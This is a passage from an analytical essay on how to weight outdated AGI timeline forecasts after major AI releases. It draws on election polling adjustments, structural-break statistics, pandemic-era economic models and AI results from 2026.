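| 2023–2035 | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 35.3% |
| 2036–2050 | 30% | 0.4 | 0.12 | 35.3% |
| Later or never | 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 29.4% |

The old median was the end of 2050. The updated median is early 2042, assuming each year within a period is equally likely. This result depends on the analyst's guesses about the chances of the release. With guesses of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, the median would have moved only to late 2047.

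Updating on several releases in a row can count the same evidence twice. Suppose ChatGPT and GPT-4, each considered alone, have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of early AGI. Applying both ratios would raise a 30% chance of early AGI to 63%. But anyone who has seen ChatGPT already expects something like GPT-4, whether or not AGI is near, so the ratio for GPT-4 given ChatGPT might be only 1.2. The forecast would then rise to 51%. The method works best for forecasters who explained what they expected, which the AI Impacts respondents did not do.

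### Borrowing other people's revisions

An analyst who has forecasts from the same people before and after a release can measure how far those forecasts moved and shift everyone else's earlier forecasts by the same amount. Almost no such data exist for ChatGPT, so the nearest substitute is the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, whose combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 to 2047.

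Scaling the remaining wait in each 2022 forecast makes more sense than subtracting 13 years from all of them. The wait for HLMI fell from about 37 years to 24, or 0.65 of its old length. A respondent who said 2030 expected to wait eight years, and 0.65 of that is about five, which gives 2028 when counted from 2023. Subtracting 13 years would instead give 2017, five years before the respondent answered the survey.

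Both adjustments turn 2060 into roughly 2047, but they also diverge for later dates. Subtraction moves 2080 to 2067, while scaling moves it to about 2061. Other results from Grace and colleagues can serve as a check because the factor of 0.65 doesn't depend on them.

| 2022 forecast | After subtracting 13 years | After scaling the wait by 0.65 | Actual 2023 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI by 2029 | 2016 | 2028 | 2027 |
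| 10% chance of FAOL by 2050 | 2037 | 2041 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL by 2164 | 2151 | 2115 | 2116 |

Scaling comes within a year on two of the three rows. Subtraction happens to be exactly right on the third, but on the other two it gives an impossible date and one that is 35 years too late. Scaling does less well on the survey's individual tasks, whose dates moved proportionally less than HLMI's. No single factor fits every question, but scaling the wait never produces a date in the past.

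Forecasters who think AGI will probably never arrive have no median date to scale, so the analyst can shift their odds instead. Between the two surveys, the probability researchers gave to HLMI by 2060 rose from 50% to roughly 56% to 60%, which multiplied the odds by about 1.3 to 1.5. The same adjustment would raise a 20% forecast from 2022 to between 24% and 27%.

The main weakness of all these shifts is that people who revise their forecasts may differ from people who don't. Suppose that after a release, 30 of a website's 100 forecasters cut their expected wait by 40%, and the other 70 leave their forecasts unchanged. The analyst can't tell from the unchanged forecasts why those 70 didn't revise. If they have stopped visiting the site, a 40% cut may be a fair guess at what they would now say. If they tried the new system and saw no reason to change their minds, the right cut for them is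 zero, and the average cut across all 100 people is 12%.

An adjusted forecast is also no longer independent of the new ones. Let O be the mean date of the people who didn't revise, and let N1 and N2 be the matched forecasters' mean dates before and after the release. Adding the matched change to the old forecasts gives O + (N2 − N1). If the analyst gives this weight w and gives the new mean, N2, the remaining weight of 1 − w, the aggregate comes to

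N2 + w(O − N1)

The new mean therefore counts in full, whatever value the analyst chooses for w. The old forecasts contribute only the gap between them and the matched group's forecasts before the release. If the matched forecasters overreact and give dates five years too early, their error makes the aggregate a full five years earlier, whereas unadjusted old forecasts would have reduced the effect.

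The problem is worse when the shift is calculated from whole surveys. Moving the 2022 survey's combined date by the change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys gives 2047, which is the 2023 result. An aggregate that included both the adjusted date and the 2023 result would count the 2023 survey twice and use no information from the 2022 one.

### Old polls and old earnings forecasts

Election forecasters routinely adjust old data, and they find out within months how well they did. Many races for the US Congress go weeks without a new poll while national opinion moves. Forecasters track that movement with the generic ballot, a poll question about which party people would vote for in their local House race. They apply a trend-line adjustment, which shifts each old poll's result by the change in the generic ballot since that poll.

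FiftyPlusOne (2026), an American polling site, corrects older polls for the full national shift since they were taken. If a poll is three weeks old and Democrats have since gained 2 points nationally, the site adds 2 points to the Democrat's share in that poll and subtracts 2 from the Republican's. FiftyPlusOne explained when it introduced its polling averages that this method takes the trend from national polls but the level from each race's own polls. *Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* describes a similar approach, in which a single statistical model fills gaps in one state's polling with information from other states and other days.

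A trend adjustment can change a forecast enough to matter. In 2008 a reader of the Princeton Election Consortium's *Spacetime rift delays update until noon* worked out that the adjustment used by FiveThirtyEight, a rival forecaster, had raised Barack Obama's lead from 3 points to 6 in Pennsylvania and from 4 to 6 in Minnesota.

Even forecasters with a good measure of the trend give an adjusted old poll less weight than a new one. FiftyPlusOne adjusts polls and also cuts their weight as they age. Early in the campaign the cut is about 3% a day, so a poll loses half its weight in about 23 days. In the last two weeks it is 14% a day, so a poll loses half its weight in under five days.

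There is less evidence that the adjustment itself improves accuracy than its popularity suggests. FiftyPlusOne reran its model on past elections and picked the winner in 96.2% of 1,959 House forecasts, but that tests the whole model, and most House seats are easy to call. *FLIPR midterms model methodology*, Silver Bulletin's description of Nate Silver's 2026 forecast, reports more useful evidence in a footnote. Silver found that a partial correction works better than a full one, so if Republicans have gained 3 points nationally since a race's last poll, the model adds only a fraction of those 3 points to their candidate's margin. The footnote gives no figures, but the result is plausible because individual races don't all follow the national trend and the measured trend is noisy.

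Both reasons apply at least as strongly to AI forecasts, so they support moving an old date only part of the way. Half the correction would move a 2022 forecast of 2080 to about 2071 instead of 2061. But half is an arbitrary choice, because nobody has a set of resolved AGI forecasts from which to estimate the right fraction, as Silver can from decades of elections.

Research on company earnings offers a more direct comparison between adjusting old forecasts and leaving them out. Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's profits at different times, so at any moment some are out of date. *Accuracy improvements from a consensus of updated individual analyst earnings forecasts* (1993) used a model to update each analyst's forecast for information that had come out since, then averaged the results. This average was less biased and more accurate than the usual alternatives, including an average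 that left out older forecasts and used only recently issued ones.

That is the best evidence in favor of adjustment, though it comes from a setting where the same analysts repeatedly make similar forecasts and soon learn the answer. Even there, individual revisions are hard to predict. In related work, Stickel could explain only about 38% of the variation in analysts' revisions with three variables, including the company's stock returns since the analyst's last forecast. Almost all of the explanatory power came from what other analysts were forecasting. An update built this way therefore relies heavily on the same forecasts it will be averaged with, which is the loss of independence described above.

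### Rerunning the model behind a forecast

If a forecast came from an explicit model, an analyst can replace the inputs that have changed and recalculate it, without relying on how other people revised theirs. One could do this with Cotra's report, whose figure for algorithmic progress is outdated.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, updates its own forecasts. It predicts when an "automated coder" will exist, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), issued three months after the group published its model, reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The group tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter.

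The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* listed a new version of a key input, the time horizon, as one of its reasons. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, defines the time horizon as the length of software task a system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI Futures Project had used the trend in time horizons to estimate how much more progress was needed to reach an automated coder.

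Updating a forecast's inputs helps little if the result depends mainly on an assumption that no data have settled. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model, compared with 8 in its own. One of the 33 controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That range is many times larger than the year and a half by which Kokotajlo revised his forecast in the spring.

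The group came to see this as a serious flaw, and later in 2026 it added two other ways of estimating how far off an automated coder is. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation would give 44 months.

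Changes like these make the series of dates harder to interpret. When a group changes both the structure of its model and the inputs, the new date reflects both the new data and the revised method. Separating the two effects would require rerunning the old model on the new data.

A model's output can also differ from its author's forecast. The model for *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for the arrival of a superhuman coder, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he allowed for mistakes and omissions in the model. An analyst who reran the model to update Lifland's forecast would need to make the same allowance.

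Rerunning a forecasting model guards against overreacting to launches. When a reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra had influenced the later 2026 forecast, one of the forecasters said no, because the forecasting model already assumed that a more powerful system would arrive every few months. A release changes this kind of forecast only if it changes one of the measured inputs.

### Asking the author again

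The most reliable way to learn what a forecaster would say now is to ask, as Epoch AI did with Samotsvety. The analyst resends the question in its original wording, replaces the old answer with the new one, and ideally records what changed the forecaster's mind. This avoids having to guess a likelihood ratio, and the new answer reflects everything the forecaster has learned since the original forecast, not just the release.

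Asking the same people again is harder with a large group because most may not reply, as Zhang and colleagues found. The analyst then has to exclude those who didn't reply or adjust their earlier answers by the change among those who did, which brings back the problem that the two groups may differ.

Even a new survey can go out of date before it closes. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability took a person about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Only people who answered after that could have taken the published result, about double the earlier figure, into account.

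### Stating the revision in advance

Forecasters can also say in advance how an event would change their forecast, a method called conditional elicitation. An organizer asks for the probability of an outcome, then for its probability if a specified event happens and if it doesn't. If the event happens, the analyst switches to the matching answer. The answers also imply the forecaster's own likelihood ratio, so the analyst doesn't have to invent one.

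In a 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to at least triple in speed before 2029. This meant that some two-year period would see at least as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024, measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. The organizers then asked them to assume that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, and the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%.

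That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.5 for the superforecasters and barely above 1 for the experts. The ratios are rough because they come from group medians in a tiny sample, but they suggest that applying the same correction to everyone after such a result would be wrong for at least one group. Both groups agreed that AI beating humans on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would give them little new information, since many already expected it by 2027. Without these answers, an analyst might have shortened everyone's timelines when it happened.

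Finding events that would change people's minds takes some work. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters about what would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would think the extinction risk was if it did or didn't occur. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by how much a forecaster should expect to revise their estimate after learning the answer, so an event that would change the estimate a lot but is almost impossible scores low.

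A milestone's fame is a poor guide to how much it should change a forecast. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass a Turing test scored 0.27% of the maximum for informativeness, compared with 6.34% for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively. The study concerned extinction, however, and a Turing test might matter more to a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

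Conditional answers only help if somebody thinks of the event beforehand. A forecaster in 2021 might have said what a much higher test score would mean, but would have needed unusual foresight to do the same for a free chatbot built on a months-old model. The method also assumes that people can predict their own reactions. According to *Contingent Belief Updating*, by Aina, Amelio and Brütt, the belief a rational person states for a hypothetical piece of news should equal the belief they hold once the news arrives. People in the paper's experiment fell short of this standard, partly because information seemed less informative to them while it was still hypothetical. If AI forecasters behave the same way, their conditional answers will tend to understate how far they later move. McCaslin and colleagues suggest comparing their forecasters' actual revisions with those the forecasters stated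 in advance, but the first of those questions don't resolve until 2030.

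## Cutoffs set by events and cutoffs set by age

Few forecasters say in advance how a release would change their minds, so an analyst usually has to use the dates to decide which forecasts count as old. An event-based rule does this in four steps.

1. Name an event and the day it became public.
2. For each forecast, find the last day on which its author made or confirmed it.
3. Give the forecast a weight of 1 if that day came after the event and 0 if it came before. (An analyst who prefers down-weighting to exclusion can use a fraction instead of 0.)
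4. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to one.

Under a calendar-based rule, the analyst chooses a half-life instead of an event. A forecast's weight is 0.5 raised to the power of its age divided by the half-life. With a half-life of 12 months, a year-old forecast gets a weight of 0.5 and a two-year-old forecast gets 0.25. A fixed window is a cruder version that gives forecasts a weight of 1 up to a chosen age and 0 beyond it. The final rescaling is the same.

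The table shows the results, before rescaling, of applying these rules to four forecasts on 1 July 2023. The forecasts' dates roughly match those of the AI Impacts survey, the close of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, Samotsvety's second forecast and Good Judgment's last round.

| Forecast made | 12-month half-life | ChatGPT cutoff | GPT-4 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2022 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
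| 31 October 2022 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 21 January 2023 | 0.74 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 May 2023 | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose, with invented dates, that the four forecasts in order put AGI at 2060, 2055, 2042 and 2040. Their simple average is 2049. Weighting them by a 12-month half-life moves the average less than two years, to 2048, while the ChatGPT cutoff gives 2041 and the GPT-4 cutoff gives 2040. The half-life gives the October and January forecasts similar weights, even though ChatGPT came out between them.

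Waiting doesn't change the average either. By July 2024 all four weights would have halved, but after rescaling them the average would still be 2048. Under exponential decay, an old forecast loses influence only when somebody adds a newer one. A fixed window, however, drops forecasts as they age. A six-month window matches the ChatGPT cutoff on 1 July 2023, but it drops the January forecast three weeks later and contains no forecasts by November.

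### Gradual change and sudden breaks

The better rule depends on how the process behind the data changes. *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich, 2013) works out the best weights to give past observations when change is gradual and when it is sudden. In the simplest case, a forecaster predicts the next value in a series of noisy measurements by taking a weighted average of the past ones, with weights chosen to minimize the expected squared error.

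If the true level drifts a little in every period and the series is long, the best weights decay almost exponentially with age. The rate of decay depends on how large the drift is compared with the noise. If the level typically drifts by about 5% of the noise's standard deviation per period, each measurement should count about 5% less than the one after it.

If the level instead jumps once and is otherwise constant, each measurement's weight depends on whether it came before or after the jump, and not on its exact age. Each newer measurement gets 1 + nλ² times the weight of each older one, where n is the number of measurements before the jump and λ is the size of the jump in standard deviations of the noise. With 95 measurements before a jump of one standard deviation and five after it, each newer measurement counts 96 times as much as each older one. The older ones still get about 17% of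 the total weight, because they carry some information and five new measurements are very few. The same compromise between bias and chance error determined the best weight for the older group of forecasters.

Pesaran and colleagues compared several schemes for a series of 100 measurements with a break after the 95th. The table gives each scheme's expected squared error divided by the error from weighting all 100 equally, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

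| Weights | Break of 0.5 standard deviations | Break of 1 | Break of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.901 | 0.610 | 0.258 |
| Post-break data only | 0.971 | 0.628 | 0.260 |
| Decay of 5% per measurement | 0.973 | 0.924 | 0.872 |

Exclusion comes very close to the best possible result when the break is large but barely improves on equal weights when it is small. Decay does badly with large breaks because it leaves about 77% of the weight on measurements from before the break.

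However, the published figures for decay look too high. Putting the same weights into the paper's error formula gives about 0.95, 0.85 and 0.74. With these figures, decay beats exclusion for the smallest break but still loses clearly for the other two. Much of its disadvantage also comes from the slow rate used. If each measurement counted 26% less than the next, decay would do as well as exclusion for a break of one standard deviation. But an analyst would choose such a fast decay only after learning that a break had happened recently, and a calendar-based rule is supposed to work without that knowledge.

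Pesaran and colleagues also found that dating a break correctly generally matters more than knowing its exact size. In a long series, any sizeable break brings the best weight on the older data close to zero, so the exact size changes that weight only slightly. In the example, doubling the break from one standard deviation to two cuts the older data's share from 17% to 5%. A wrong date puts some measurements in the wrong group. If the analyst starts the "new" data five measurements too early, half of those data are old, and the relative error rises from 0.63 to 0.71 for the smaller break and from 0.26 to 0.45 for the larger.

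Analysts rarely know the date of the break, so the paper derives robust weights by averaging over all the dates on which it could have happened. These weights form a smooth curve that rises steeply towards the newest data. Simulations with the same 100 measurements compared these weights with a cutoff at an estimated date.

| Weights | Break of 0.5 standard deviations | Break of 1 | Break of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
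| Post-break data only, estimated date | 1.039 | 0.839 | 0.319 |
| Robust, break could be anywhere | 0.953 | 0.867 | 0.775 |
| Robust, break somewhere in the last quarter | 0.912 | 0.701 | 0.473 |

Using a cutoff at an estimated date was worse than ignoring the break when the break was smallest, because the estimate was so often wrong. The cutoff worked better for the largest break, whose date was easy to find. For breaks in between, it helped a lot to know only that the break lay in the last quarter of the series.

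Real data gave a similar result. Pesaran and colleagues forecast economic growth in nine industrial countries from 1994 to 2009. Using only data from after the estimated breaks raised the squared error of their next-quarter forecasts by about 11%, and robust weights reduced it by about 10%.

### From measurements to opinions

An analyst combining AI forecasts faces the same trade-off between a few recent data points and many biased ones. The warning about dates also applies, because the Metaculus readings date the turn in AGI forecasts only to within half a year.

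Other parts of the theory apply less well to opinions. A growth figure from 1998 may measure that year's growth accurately and mislead forecasters only because the economy has since changed. AGI forecasts from 2022 and 2023 concern the same future event, and only the forecasters' information changed between them, so the newer forecasts may be biased too. Economists can also check their weights against next quarter's growth, but nobody can yet check a method for weighting AGI forecasts.

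Forecasters also don't all react to a release at once, since they try the new model or hear about it from colleagues at different times. If 100 forecasters each change their minds suddenly, but on different days over 18 months, their average forecast changes smoothly. Gradual decay may therefore suit a large, varied crowd, while a cutoff suits a small team that forecast together before and after a release.

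Forecasts can change direction more than once. Pesaran and colleagues show that when there are two breaks, the oldest data sometimes deserve more weight than the newest, because their error offsets an opposite error in the middle period. This could apply to published AGI forecasts, which have reversed direction since 2023. But an analyst would need to know the size and direction of each error to use this result, and nobody knows them for AGI forecasts.

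Sometimes a cutoff that seems to depend only on age is really based on an event. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (Pesaran and Smith, 2024) recounts a parliamentary hearing in May 2023 where the committee's chair asked why the Bank of England, which is over 300 years old, considered only the last 30 years when judging the risks to inflation. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, answered that policy had been different in those years because the Bank had been aiming at an inflation target. The 30-year limit was therefore an event-based cutoff expressed as an age. Its drawback was that the three decades before 2020 contained no shocks as large as the pandemic or the invasion of Ukraine.

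### Choosing the event

Analysts who use an event-based rule for AI have to choose the event, and that choice can decide the result. On 1 July 2023, the January forecast makes up half of the aggregate if the cutoff is ChatGPT's release, and none of it if the cutoff is GPT-4's. Both cutoffs are defensible, so someone who has already seen the forecasts can pick the one that gives the answer they prefer, perhaps without noticing.

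Most of the shift in forecasts may also come before a famous release, as it did on Metaculus before ChatGPT. A cutoff at ChatGPT's release treats a forecast from October 2022 like one from October 2021, even though the later forecaster could have known about Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato. Moving the cutoff back to spring 2022 would fix that, but the AI Impacts survey from that summer would then fall after the cutoff. Most of its respondents followed AI forecasting much less closely than Metaculus users did and may not have absorbed those papers by then.

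If an analyst resets the cutoff at every important release, the rule works like a short age limit. Chinchilla, PaLM, Gato, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all appeared within 12 months, so the cutoff would have been reset every three months or slightly less, on average. AI Impacts left more than a year between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, so for most of that time the aggregate would have contained no large survey of researchers.

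### Election polls after a change of candidate

On 21 July 2024, Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race and endorsed Kamala Harris, who soon became the Democrats' candidate. Election forecasters were left with months of polls about a contest that would no longer take place. The withdrawal was an unusually clear event, but not all forecasters used its date as their cutoff.

Silver Bulletin's *How the election model handles a candidate swap* explains that Nate Silver's model normally uses polls from the whole year before an election. Old polls have almost no effect on its estimate of the current race, but they help with other estimates, such as which polling firms tend to favor one party. After Harris replaced Biden as the candidate, Silver used only polls that began interviewing on 28 June or later, although Biden didn't withdraw until 21 July. Biden had debated Donald Trump on 27 June,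 and pollsters immediately began asking much more often about a race between Harris and Trump. Silver's cutoff was therefore based on when useful data arrived rather than on the official announcement. He accepted that one could argue for an earlier date or for 21 July, but doubted that it would make much difference.

*A forecast of the 2024 presidential election* (Rieke, 2024) kept more of the earlier polls. Its model included polls about Harris from before Biden withdrew, with an adjustment for her being a hypothetical candidate then. It also used the old polls of Biden against Trump to estimate the pollsters' biases, the similarities between states and how fast opinion can change, then discarded its result for the Biden race.

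538 (2024), the site formerly called FiveThirtyEight, didn't restart its forecast until 23 August, after rebuilding the model. The old version had relied too heavily on background conditions such as economic growth. On 21 July it had Trump ahead by 0.3 points in Pennsylvania, when combining the state's polls with those conditions would have given a lead of 2.6 points. The difference between 538's July and August forecasts therefore combines the effects of a new candidate and a new model.

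The case for excluding old polls in the 2024 election was stronger than the case for excluding old AI forecasts, because the question had changed. A poll of Biden against Trump doesn't measure support for Harris, but a 2022 forecast of when AGI will arrive answers a question people still ask. If obsolete polls were worth keeping for what they showed about pollsters, old AI forecasts may be worth keeping for similar reasons. The forecasts in the 2022 AI Impacts survey may be outdated, but they still show how much a question's wording changes the dates people give, which can help analysts interpret newer surveys.

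### Economic data from the pandemic

Economists had a different problem in 2020, because their newest data looked unreliable. US unemployment rose by about 10 percentage points in April, roughly a hundred times its usual monthly change. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) asked how to handle such months in a vector autoregression (VAR), a standard model that predicts each of several economic variables from the past values of all of them.

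Because Lenza and Primiceri knew exactly when the disruption began, their model could estimate how much larger than normal each month's surprises were. They were about 17 times larger in March, 70 times in April and 20 times in May. The model then divides each month's data by that factor. Since it works with squared errors, April has about 1/4,900 of a normal month's influence, which is almost the same as excluding it.

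Leaving out the three months gave very similar estimates of how the variables affect one another, while treating them as ordinary data produced nonsense. But forecasts from the model without the pandemic months had far too little uncertainty, because they were based on the calmer economy before the pandemic. The 2020 abstract warns that ignoring these data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2022), describes this only as a possibility.

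Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, recommend dropping data from March to June 2020 and keeping everything before and after. They published monthly forecasts for the US economy from April 2020 to August 2021, using a model estimated only on data up to January 2020. It did poorly in the second quarter of 2020, but from July onward it was about as accurate as the median answer in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running poll of economists. When they tried Lenza and Primiceri's method, the central forecasts were similar, but the ranges around them were unreasonably wide because the method assumed that the extra volatility would fade slowly.

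Both pairs of economists discounted the data from the shock and kept the data from before it. Excluding pre-release AI forecasts does the opposite, because it drops the older data and keeps the newer. The economists' choice worked because the relationships in the older data still held well enough to produce good forecasts, but an analyst can't assume the same of people's beliefs about AI before ChatGPT. In AI, the closest match to the months the economists discounted would be the first days after a launch, when forecasters are reacting to demonstrations and to each other.

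Their disagreement about uncertainty applies more directly. The four invented forecasts span 20 years, but the two made after ChatGPT's release are only two years apart. Nobody learned enough from ChatGPT to predict the arrival of AGI that precisely. An analyst who excludes the older forecasts can take the central date from the newer ones, but should report a range much wider than the gap between them.

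### Ways to improve an event-based rule

The simplest way to guard against a convenient choice of event is to publish, before any of the events happen, a list of the kinds that will count and how each will change the weights. Silver's model had such a list in 2024, which covered debates, party conventions, vice-presidential nominations, candidates clinching their nominations, and candidates entering or leaving the race.

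Silver's model doesn't treat those events as cutoffs either. Silver Bulletin describes them as leaps in "political time". A day with a debate counts as a week, because polls typically move about as much after a debate as in a normal week of campaigning. Older polls therefore lose influence faster when a lot is happening, but none loses all its influence at once.

An analyst could age AI forecasts in the same way. If ChatGPT and GPT-4 each add six months to the age of every earlier forecast, and the half-life is still 12 months, the four weights in the earlier example change from 0.50, 0.63, 0.74 and 0.89 to 0.25, 0.32, 0.52 and 0.89, and the average moves from 2048 to 2045. Someone who considers GPT-4 unimportant would get a slightly different answer, but the January forecast wouldn't go from half the aggregate to nothing. The six-month figure is a guess. Silver can look at how polls moved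 after decades of debates, but far fewer major AI releases have good forecasts from both before and after them.

A surprise threshold keeps too many events from counting as cutoffs. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) presents a test for whether a break in a time series was large enough for a forecaster to gain by discarding the older data. Across a large set of economic and financial series, it detected one-third to one-half as many breaks as a standard test for whether a break happened at all.

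In the earlier example, 80 people made forecasts before a release and 20 after it, and their predicted dates have a standard deviation of 10 years. By the same reasoning, counting all 100 equally is more accurate than excluding the 80 as long as the earlier group's bias is below 2.5 years. If each group also has a shared error of 4 years, the limit rises to about 3.8 years. A release that should move a well-informed forecaster by about a year therefore doesn't justify a cutoff, however much publicity it gets.

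An analyst can't observe the bias, so in practice the threshold has to be based on what forecasters said. For example, an event could count only if they had given it less than, say, a 10% chance of happening by then. The analyst should also explain in advance why the event bears on the date of AGI, because surprise alone isn't enough.

### The mathematical results of November 2026

VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and proofs that separated major classes of problem in algebraic complexity theory. The Riemann proof came out on 20 November. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given its AGI dates in April and May, with medians close to 2050. On 1 December, those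 forecasts would have about two thirds of their original weight under a 12-month half-life, but none under a cutoff at the Riemann proof.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind that month shows the problem with that cutoff. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November, Patel predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The Riemann proof came a week later, so it can't have caused the change.

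Patel described three months of rethinking, which included debates with other people. The mathematical evidence was an AI solution, found in 88 hours, to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar award. Patel had already discussed the solution in the podcast episode *Noam Brown* on 17 September (Patel, 2026). Patel also cited evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. METR had spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because of its use of AI.

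A cutoff on 20 November would discard both Patel's new forecast and the panel's, although Patel had seen most of what changed and the panel had seen almost none of it. A cutoff in mid-September would keep Patel's forecast and discard the panel's. As with ChatGPT, the best-known event came late in the period of change.

It is less clear how far the mathematics should move the panel's dates. Patel argues that AI is good at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that this ability is even more useful in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians mainly want understanding, whereas an AI company wants any training method that works, even if nobody can explain it. Patel also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities.

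The panel's definition of AGI requires more than this, because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and in most of those nobody can check the work the way a computer checks a proof. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. The mathematical results therefore matter to the panel's question mainly if AI takes over AI research and then produces much more general systems. Panelists who think this is likely have good reason to move their dates much earlier, while those who expect other obstacles have less reason to do so.

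People who had seen the same results still disagreed a week after the Riemann proof. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a debate published on 27 November, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, so an informed person could know about the autumn's mathematics and still expect to wait 14 years, though this doesn't show whether Erdil had changed his forecast. The panel's range wasn't far from this. Assuming AGI arrives this century, its experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039.

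So the panel's forecasts are probably somewhat out of date, for reasons that built up from the late summer, and it is better to down-weight them than to exclude them. Under the combined rule, an analyst could treat the autumn's mathematical results as one event worth six months of extra age. The panel's weight on 1 December would then fall from about 0.67 to 0.47. Counting the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results separately would cut the panel's weight to 0.33. It would also cut the weight of Patel's forecast, then less than three weeks old, to 0.68, because of a result that continued a trend Patel had already taken into account.

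The panel's own predictions are a better test of whether its forecasts are out of date than the Riemann proof is. Its members also forecast when AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. If METR finds that AI has this ability in 2026 or early 2027, that would contradict the panel's predictions about the pace of progress and be a much stronger reason to set aside its AGI dates.

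## Keeping earlier forecasts as a record

Anyone who later wants to check the panel's dates for eight-hour software tasks will need the forecasts exactly as its members gave them. An analyst who has moved a date to account for a later release can't use the new date to judge the original forecaster, because the adjustment uses information the forecaster didn't have. Even when the original forecasts have no weight in a current estimate, an analyst can use them to score the people who made them, find out whether a group usually expects too much progress or too little, and see what people believed before an event.

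People easily undervalue that last use because surprising events soon seem predictable. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers thought AI would have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27 years. That was the longest estimate for any of the survey's 39 tasks, and AI solved one such problem three years later. Without the survey, people might now think the field had expected the results of autumn 2026.

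### Scores from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the first scores from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which closed a month before ChatGPT's release. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
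|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But better language models contributed to every result, so the misses are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If a single cause had decided all four, the chance of them all happening would be the lowest probability each group gave to any one result, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. An event with an 8.6% chance should happen about once in twelve such questions, so the experts' record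 is poor but not absurd, while the superforecasters' is harder to excuse.

However, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The superforecasters did better on climate technology, for example. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Caution about new technology was right for carbon capture, though it was wrong for AI. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much.

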